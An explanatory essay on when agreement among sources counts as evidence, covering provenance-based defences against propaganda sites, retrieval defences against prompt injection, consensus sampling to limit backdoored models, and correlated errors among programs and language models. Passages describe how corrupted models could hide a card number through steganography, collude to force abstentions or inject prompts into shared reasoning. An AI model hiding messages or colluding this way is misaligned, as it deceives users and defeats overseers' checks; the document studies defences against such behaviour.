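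An attacker who knows about the method can avoid such mistakes by filling their sites with accurate, independently written articles and adding the same false claim to every site. The sites would then share only one error, on the question the program is trying to answer. New sites also have no history to compare. A shared error does not prove that one site copied the other, since both may have relied on the same mistaken report.

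### Counting origins instead of pages

A more direct approach is to record where each page got its information and count the distinct origins. Suppose ten pages discuss whether a factory explosion was sabotage. Six sites say it was, and all six took the story from one Telegram channel. Three newspapers say it was an accident, based on the same news agency report. A local paper agrees with the newspapers, based on its own interview with the fire service.

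| Claim | Pages | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 6 | 1 (a Telegram channel) |
| Accident | 4 | 2 (a news agency and a local reporter) |

The false claim has a majority of six pages to four, but counting each origin only once gives the true claim a majority of two to one. This also lowers the count of honest sources, because respectable newspapers copy from news agencies too.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, built a rule of this kind for robots that hand objects to people. They proved that a program can't work out from the signals' values alone how many origins they have. Two identical readings might come from two photographs or from one photograph analysed twice, so the program needs a separate record of where each signal came from.

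Their rule puts signals with a common origin into one group. For each possible action, it takes the smallest amount of evidence in each group and adds these amounts together. Suppose three signals support handing over a cup, with strengths of 4, 6 and 3, and the last two come from the same view of the scene. Simple addition gives 13, but the rule gives 4 + 3 = 7. Further copies of a signal add nothing to the total. In a test with camera images, Jin and colleagues increased the copies of each output from one to eight, and all 720 of the system's decisions stayed the same.

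They also ran a simulation in which the robot received three signals, based on the spoken command, the geometry of the scene and the risk along the robot's path. The geometry and risk signals had the same origin. In 2,400 cases, the researchers made all three signals support the wrong action with high confidence. The system's final check sends such cases to a person for confirmation because the three signals come from only two origins.

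These cases show how the check works, but they are weak evidence that it can tell correct actions from incorrect ones. When signals agreed confidently and unanimously, the rule required them to come from three separate origins. The simulation had only two, so the rule would also have sent correct actions to a person whenever the signals agreed this way. When Jin and colleagues left out the 2,400 constructed cases, the advantage of checking for corroboration disappeared.

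The rule would face further problems on the open web. Jin and colleagues supplied the provenance records, whereas the operator of a propaganda site has no reason to disclose that its pages were copied from a Telegram channel. Without that record, the rule would count the pages as separate origins. An attacker could also use false records to block a true claim. The rule merges any two groups that share a member, so a page that claimed to draw on both the news agency and the local paper would merge their two votes into one. If that page gave the true claim no support, the smallest value in the group would be zero, and the evidence from the agency and the paper would no longer count.

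### Making identities expensive

A search company that cannot trace every claim to its origin can still make false identities harder to use. It could, for example, count only sites with a verified owner, or only those with several years of history. According to Centrum.cz, the Pravda network's operator opened 41 new domains between April and December 2022. Under a rule requiring three years of history, none of them would have counted before 2025. That delay would have been useful, but the domains would have qualified by now.

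Search rankings already make it harder for one actor to promote many sites, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, therefore gives higher-ranked pages more influence. One version draws small samples from 50 pages, choosing higher-ranked pages more often. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini performed on Natural Questions when one page contained a prompt injection.

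| Rank of the false page | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| No false page | 68.6 |
| 50th | 68.6 |
| 25th | 67.4 |
| 1st | 60.8 |

An attacker who could reach only the bottom of the list achieved nothing. Xiang and colleagues had been less willing to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate those too, so RobustRAG gives every page the same weight. An attacker may also be able to use an existing site's good reputation instead of building one. Demos warned about false material on sites that look credible, and an edit to Wikipedia appears on one of the highest-ranked sites in the world.

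How much a site should cost depends on the attacker. If four honest pages discuss a subject, an attacker needs five false ones for a simple majority, so at $1,000 per site the attack would cost $5,000. That might deter a fraudster, but not a government. A price high enough to deter a government would also exclude small local publishers, which may be the only honest sources on a subject like the Estonian treason case.

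## Can several models be combined so that one corrupted model cannot decide the output?

A developer can ask several language models the same question and give each model one vote. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in one of them, the others can outvote it. Voting works well when the answer is a number or a name, but it is much harder to apply to an essay or a computer program.

### Asking one model several times

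A developer with only one model can still hold a vote by running it several times. Separate runs can reason differently because tokens are sampled at random. Self-consistency, a technique from 2022, takes the most common final answer across these runs. If a model gets a particular question right in 70% of runs, the majority of five independent runs is right about 84% of the time.

Taking a majority vote among several runs of the same model removes random errors but not flaws in the model itself. If the model is right in only 40% of runs and makes the same mistake in all the others, a vote among five runs lowers its accuracy to 32%. A backdoor can be worse, because every run may show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, so that the vote is unanimous. To remove a planted defect, a developer needs votes from models that do not have it.

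Repeated answers are also weak evidence if they come from a single run. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested a shortcut that involves prompting a model for its current answer at intervals while it reasons and stopping it once several successive answers match. On 500 maths problems with three runs each, the first three matching answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished reasoning. Each set of matching answers came from one unfinished line of reasoning, so the match showed only that the model had not yet changed its answer.

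### Why free text needs more than a vote

Suppose a reply has 20 places where two wordings are equally good. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions, so two uncorrupted models that choose at random will write the same one about once in a million attempts. A rule that accepts only identical replies would therefore reject almost everything.

A program that instead checks whether the replies mean the same thing, as some defences for web search do, can miss harm in details that don't change the apparent meaning. A corrupted model could use steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text or images, to encode a credit card number in its choices between equally good words. Similarly, two programs can appear to do the same job when one has a deliberate security hole. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites mathematical results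 showing that no inspector, human or machine, can reliably find every such flaw by examining the output alone.

Their alternative is to compare probabilities. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so a program can calculate how likely one model was to write a text that another model wrote. If Model 2 was about as likely as Model 1 to write a particular reply, using it is about as safe as relying on Model 2, even if Model 1 is corrupted. Kalai (2025) pointed out in a talk that people cannot make this comparison. For example, nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

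### Keeping what two models both support

The method builds on earlier work about copyright. A model may reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data, and the developer may not know which works the data contains. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed splitting the data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then training a model on each half. The combined model gives each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

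In one example, two models each reproduce a different copyrighted work half the time and otherwise write ordinary text drawn from the same distribution. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each copyrighted work gets a probability of zero because one of the models has never seen it and never writes it. Ordinary text keeps its total probability of one half, which rescaling doubles to 1, so the combined model never copies either work.

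The share that remains before rescaling is the overlap, the probability that the models assign in common to the same outputs. Vyas and colleagues proved that the combined model is at most 1/overlap times as likely to copy a work as the model that never saw it, or at most twice as likely when the overlap is one half. They called a model near access-free if it stays within such a limit for every copyrighted work.

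Calculating the overlap exactly would mean checking every possible text. Narang and colleagues' minimum rule for fine-tuned models avoids this by rescaling after each token, but the rescaling factors multiply. If two models overlap by 95% at each token, the probability of an unwanted 200-token text could rise by a factor of up to (1/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 28,500. In Vyas and colleagues' alternative, a program draws a complete output from any model, keeps it only if both separately trained models give it enough probability, and otherwise draws again.

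Near access-freeness compares a model with one that was not trained on a given work, so it does not rule out all copying. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, both models will reproduce it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, though it adds that the definition may be useful in many natural settings.

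### The median of several models

In the copyright problem, both models are uncorrupted but have memorized different works. Kalai and colleagues considered *k* models, of which at least *s* are safe, meaning they are very unlikely to produce unsafe outputs. The others may be corrupted, and nobody knows which they are.

The first method was to take the median, or middle value, of the models' probabilities for each possible output and then rescale the results. Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs, of which two, *a* and *b*, are acceptable and the third is unsafe.

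| | *a* | *b* | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 3 (corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

The average would return the unsafe output a third of the time, and the median never would. As with the thermometers, a corrupted minority cannot push the median outside the range of the safe models' values. Rescaling can still increase the risk, so Kalai and colleagues proved a bound that takes this into account:

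risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe models' risks) / (overlap of the safe models).

As with the smaller-of-two rule, nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median. The bound also requires a majority of the models to be safe, and it depends on an overlap that the developer cannot measure without knowing which models are safe.

### How consensus sampling works

Consensus sampling replaces the median with a procedure that a computer can run:

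1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*. Accept the output with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the output is rejected, go back to step 1. After *R* rejections, abstain.

With *s* = 2 in the example, the two lowest probabilities for *a* are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. The average of all three is 0.367, so the program accepts *a* with probability 0.25 / 0.367 = 0.68.

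| Output | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it once drawn | Chance of returning it in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.367 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| *b* | 0.300 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Each round therefore returns an output with probability 0.45 and never returns the unsafe one. All five rounds return nothing with probability 0.55⁵, so the program abstains about 5% of the time.

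An output can be accepted only if at least *k* − *s* + 1 models give it a nonzero probability, because otherwise the *s* lowest probabilities are all zero. This quorum, two out of three here, is one more than the number of models that may be corrupted.

### Why the risk stays low

The chance of drawing an output is the average of all *k* probabilities, and step 3 divides by that same average. The two cancel, so the chance of returning the output in a given round is simply the average of its *s* lowest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over any other group of *s* models, including the *s* safest. Adding this up over all the unsafe outputs and all *R* rounds gives

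risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safest *s* models).

Suppose Models 1 and 2 each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the unsafe output, while Model 3 still always produced it. Model 3 would propose it in about a third of rounds, but the program would accept it only about once in 334 proposals. With five rounds, the risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.5%, and would actually be about 0.2%.

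The method doesn't require a definition of "unsafe", because the bound holds for every possible set of outputs at once. It also doesn't require most of the models to be safe. With *s* = 1, one safe model is enough to limit the risk, although any one corrupted model can then block every output.

The same reasoning limits how much information corrupted models can hide in the output, a technique called steganography. Kalai and colleagues proved that the method behaves exactly as if a program had drawn *R* outputs from the safe models alone and then let the corrupted models choose one of them or abstain. A choice among these *R* + 1 options can convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits beyond what the safe models' own outputs reveal. With five rounds (*R* = 5), the limit is about 2.6 bits, far fewer than the 67 needed for a 20-digit card number.

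The table shows how the number of rounds affects the example. The risk limits are multiples of the safe models' average risk.

| Rounds | Abstains, % | Risk limit for any models | Risk limit for these models | Leakage limit, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

For these three models, the risk limit would never exceed 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2, even if the program continued until it accepted something. But if the chance of acceptance were one in a million per round, the same calculation would allow the risk to rise a millionfold. The program must stop after a fixed number of rounds because the overlap among the safe models is unknown. Kalai and colleagues also proved that no other method can match both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk limit of consensus sampling for a given set of models.

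### How often it abstains

Always abstaining would be safe but useless, so the method also needs a limit on abstention. This limit does require a safe majority. For three models with *s* = 2, it is

probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − overlap/2)^*R*,

where the overlap is that of the two safe models. Models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the limit for five rounds is 0.55⁵, exactly what the example gave. Model 3 was already doing as much as it could to cause abstention, by giving no probability to anything the others would write. If the safe models overlapped by only 0.2, it would take 44 rounds to bring the limit below 1%. With more than three models, the divisor is *s*, and the relevant overlap is the largest one among any *k* − *s* + 1 of the safe models.

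Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. The altered pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an altered picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

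The researchers described this as a sanity check. The corrupted source gave zero probability to every picture except its own, which made it easy to exclude. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. Different models that write long texts would be a much harder test.

### Long texts and repeated use

Small differences in style can greatly reduce the overlap between models. Suppose a reply involves 100 choices between two wordings, and one safe model picks the first wording 60% of the time while another picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 on a single choice but only about 0.04 on the whole reply. If a third, corrupted model assigned zero probability to anything they wrote, the system would abstain after five rounds about 89% of the time. With 1,000 choices, the safe models' overlap would be less than one in a billion.

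Real models may do better than this, because their later choices depend on earlier ones. A model that reads a passage with British spelling will probably continue in British spelling, even if it would have started with American. Even so, Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between models trained the same way.

Overlap is higher when there are few acceptable answers, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggested having a small, trusted model write the text while large models give short hints or check the result. A developer could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^*L*, up to a maximum of 1. With *L* = 5, the program would accept outputs up to 32 times as often, but the risk limit would also be 32 times as high. The paper's experiments did not test any of these suggestions.

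The guarantees apply to one prompt at a time, and risk and leakage can accumulate over many replies. At 2.6 bits per reply, a corrupted model could in principle reveal a 20-digit card number over 26 replies. If the safe models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of an unsafe output, five rounds limit the risk to five in a billion per reply. At a million replies a day, the upper limit on the chance of at least one unsafe reply rises by 0.5 percentage points a day and reaches 100% after 200 days, when it no longer guarantees anything.

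The method also does little against failures that are already common. In his talk, Kalai gave the example of jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. If a safe model had a 5% chance of failing this way, a tenfold limit would allow a 50% chance. And if all the models share a weakness, their agreement on an unsafe output makes the program more likely to accept it. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider the method best suited to harms that a sound model would almost never cause by accident, such as hidden messages and planted security holes.

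Finally, the program must know each model's true probabilities. The proof does not cover a corrupted model that can misreport them. A developer who runs the models can read the probabilities directly, but a service that returns only text does not provide them.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often, especially when corrupted models collude by giving good outputs very low probabilities. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which starts with the same *R* rounds but records the rejected outputs. If every round ends in rejection, the algorithm shortlists up to *s* of the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest total.

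The table shows the results of their simulations. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Corrupted models | Method | Answers from safe models, % | No answer, % | Answers from corrupted models, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Original | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| Fewer than half | Reliable | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Half | Original | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
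| Half | Reliable | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Colluding | Reliable | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

Cui and colleagues reported that their method raised the "safe rate", the share of answers from safe models, about fivefold on average. But this measure counts every abstention as a failure of safety. The new method also returned about twice as many answers from corrupted models as the original. Its advantage is clearer among the answers each method gave. When the corrupted models colluded, 68% of the new method's answers came from safe models, compared with 9% for the original.

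Neither figure measures how often the answers were unsafe. A corrupted model can propose a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is most likely to accept an answer that the safe models could easily have written. The corrupted models were simulated by altering the probabilities of safe models.

In the small example, consensus sampling abstains on 5% of attempts and never returns the unsafe output. With the same settings, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which has to answer, would return it about 1.7% of the time. If at least four of the five rejected outputs are unsafe, the shortlist of two must include an unsafe one, and Model 3's probability of 1 then gives that output the largest total.

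The risk bound of Cui and colleagues accounts for this possibility by adding the probability that all *R* rounds fail, multiplied by the risk of the fallback. They treat this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as *R* grows. That is reasonable when the models overlap substantially, but consensus sampling seldom abstains in that case anyway. In the example with 100 choices of wording, all five rounds fail 89% of the time, so the bound would allow almost any risk.

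Two additions might reduce the problem. The first tosses a coin after *R* failures to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. The second records which model gave each answer the highest probability, and excludes that model from similar tasks if somebody later finds the answer unsafe. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were corrupted. But this method can exclude a model only after somebody has recognised the harm, which may never happen with a hidden message.

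### When most of the models are corrupted

If three of five models are corrupted, an ordinary vote would return their answer. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 still limits the risk, but the corrupted models can force it to abstain every time. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu et al., 2026) looked for a way to recover the right answer instead.

Better vote counting provably cannot stop corrupted models from deciding the output. Suppose three models answer X and two answer Y. If two models are corrupted, X may be right, and if three are corrupted, Y may be right. The votes are the same in both cases, so a rule that treats all models and answers alike cannot be reliable in both. A successful method has to use more than the final answers.

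Liu and colleagues had five copies of a model write each response together. The copies take turns adding at most 100 tokens, and each reads everything written so far, so an uncorrupted copy can correct an error before the response reaches its conclusion. The system produces five responses this way and takes a vote among their answers.

The researchers corrupted a copy by adding to its prompt a sentence that expressed confidence in a particular wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions.

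| Model | Two of five corrupted: plain vote, % | Writing together, % | Three of five corrupted: plain vote, % | Writing together, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8 | 79.0 | 11.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 88.3 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 81.2 | 64.1 | 17.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.2 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 26.5 | 55.6 |

Across six sets of questions, writing together raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 percentage points when three or four copies were corrupted. With one or two corrupted, the average gain was only 0.1 points, and some models did much worse than with a plain vote. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 17 points on the algebra questions, perhaps because writing together exposes the uncorrupted copies to the corrupted copies' reasoning, while a plain vote keeps them separate.

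The timing of the exchange mattered. In a debate, each copy wrote a complete answer, read the others' answers and then revised its own. Debate raised accuracy by only 4 points over a plain vote when most copies were corrupted. It also used more computation than writing together, which took about 10% longer than voting on one model.

When three of five copies are corrupted, the honest minority can still succeed if its two turns help more than the three corrupted turns harm. Liu and colleagues measured this on 32 algebra questions by checking, after each turn, how strongly an uncorrupted model favoured the right answer over the planted one. On a logarithmic scale, an honest turn added 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn subtracted 0.047. A full cycle of five turns therefore moved the response towards the right answer by about 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 = 0.56.

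The corrupted turns did so little harm because the copies were ordinary models that had received one misleading sentence. They read the honest copies' reasoning and often followed it. Some answered correctly even without that help. Qwen3-30B got 61.7% of the algebra questions right when all five copies were corrupted. A stronger instruction that the model "MUST" choose the wrong answer produced a similar pattern, but the size of the recovery varied between models.

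A Byzantine participant could ignore good reasoning and use each of its turns to repeat the false answer, or to write a prompt injection that the honest copies would then read. Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program could check, and left for future work any test of adversaries that adapt to the conversation.

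## What is agreement worth when sources make the same mistakes?

Sources can make the same mistake even if nobody has corrupted them. If ten thermometers come from a factory that set them all one degree too high, they will agree closely and all be wrong. Voting and averaging remove only the errors that differ from source to source, so agreement is worth less when the sources share more of their error.

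### The effective number of sources

Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors show no tendency to rise and fall together, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

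σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent sources has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
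| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The limit is 1/ρ because each source's error includes a part common to all the sources, with variance ρσ², and averaging shrinks only the rest. At ρ = 0.5, going from ten sources to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent source. Adding one equally accurate source with independent errors adds a full one, if the developer gives it enough weight.

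The formula still makes the sources look more reliable than they are, in two ways. An error that is the same on every occasion, such as the factory's one-degree error, does not affect ρ, and averaging does not reduce it. ρ also describes only how sources err by accident, so it cannot show how they would behave if an adversary controlled them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Running three copies of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains the mistake. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write the program from the same specification and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Its predicted reliability depended on the teams' programs failing independently.

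In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system. The program had to check fifteen conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

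Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

In tests on a million inputs, one Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same input about twice. They did so 325 times, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

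Some of the programmers made the same mistake in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

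### What the dispute settled

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams used six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

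In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this study had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had never tested for independence. Different faults can also cause joint failures. In their own experiment, programs had often failed on the same input because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. They added that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ.

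Knight and Leveson's strongest answer to their critics was a larger experiment led by NASA. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* starts by observing that hardware parts wear out independently, but that design mistakes can't be assumed to occur independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. One of the researchers, John Kelly, was among the critics.

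However, the same figures show that voting helped. In the original experiment, the average failure rate fell from 700 per million inputs for single programs to 40 per million for groups of three. In NASA's experiment, it fell from 6,000 to 200. If the programs in the original experiment had failed independently at the same individual rates, a typical group of three would have failed only about once per million inputs. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

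Knight and Leveson had claimed only that designers could not rely on the predicted reliability of N-version programming, not that the method was useless. The experiments did not settle how far a better development process could reduce joint failures. Years later, Michael Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

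Testing cannot establish whether sources fail independently in the most critical systems. American aviation rules effectively allow a critical system one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that arguments from judgement were too weak to replace experiment.

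### Coding agents repeat the experiment

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write, run and correct programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million test inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

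Using a different language or agent did not prevent programs from making the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs written in different languages, each of which had failed at least once. In 81 of the 146 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be much larger than necessary. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13.

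Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. These figures are less impressive than they look, though Ron and colleagues took them as strong evidence for the method. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on their own, so any group with two of these was bound to succeed, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844 successful groups. One bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting removed nearly all of its failures because no other program was as bad. The groups that did fail failed about 416 times each on average, mostly because two of their members shared a fault, which voting did little to correct.

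### Language models choose the same wrong answers

The same problem arises when a developer asks several language models a question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

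Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 2% of their agreed answers are wrong. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other has an even chance of being wrong too, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are then both right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, so about 8% of their agreed answers are wrong. That is still better than a single model's 20% error rate, but about four times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

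Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same developer with about 2 points more. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

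Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to mark another's work. If both make the same mistake, the marker counts it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used models as markers on Helm, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

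For predictions, the correlations between models' errors fit the formula for effective sources more directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. An error was the difference between the estimate and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was almost the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

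When their errors have a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The most accurate model had a mean squared error of 0.161. Based on Spiro's figures, averaging all three models would reduce this to only about 0.150. The human forecasters on the website that supplied the questions had an error of 0.084.

Part of that correlation is unavoidable, though. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and each says 50%, give or take an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both estimates are about 50 points too low when a coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.96, even though their mistakes of judgement are unrelated. Real events are also partly unpredictable, so a correlation of 0.77 does not show that the models share 77% of their faults.

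All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, on average by 7 to 14 percentage points depending on the model, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their estimates would still leave a bias of about 11 points.

### Shared faults or hard questions?

A similar problem affects multiple-choice tests. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models each get 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 50% right. On any given question, the two models' errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 27.5% of questions overall, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 0.275², or 7.6%. Both are actually wrong on 12.6%, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions.

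Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reexamined the leaderboard data with this in mind. "Monoculture" is a term for many decision-makers relying on systems that behave alike. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which gives the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right as

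Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. They fitted these values to the data and measured how much the models still agreed beyond what the formula predicted. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

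That could mean that the models were fairly independent, but another experiment gave reason to doubt it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared once they added models from other companies. Under their method, a mistake that every model in the dataset makes counts as evidence that the question is hard. The method can detect a shared weakness only if other models get the question right, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it extends to every model in the dataset.

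Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. The data alone cannot determine which causes of agreement to treat as normal, so the analyst has to decide. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to reveal their dependence. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, they concluded that some monoculture was real, because the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects.

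Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own level of difficulty, so a false answer that nearly every model tends to choose counts as a hard item, and the resulting agreement as normal. This weakens the claim that agreement on wrong answers proves that models share hidden defects. It does not make a vote among those models any safer, because a false answer that most of them choose can still win the vote. Knight and Leveson had argued that the reason programs fail on the same input does not matter for a system in operation.

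The cause of the shared mistakes matters more when a developer looks for a remedy. If models fail together because they share training data or an architecture, models built differently could outvote them or at least disagree with them. If they fail because the question is hard, another model of the same general kind will probably fail too, and the system needs new information or should abstain.

### Making sources fail differently

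The programs in both experiments had separate authors, and the agents' programs were also written in three languages, but nobody had designed the programs to avoid one another's mistakes. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways in which several parts could fail together, then change the designs to prevent it. In software, the equivalent might be to require one program to find the smallest circle by formula and another by searching. The two methods would be less likely to go wrong on the same triangles, but this approach works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

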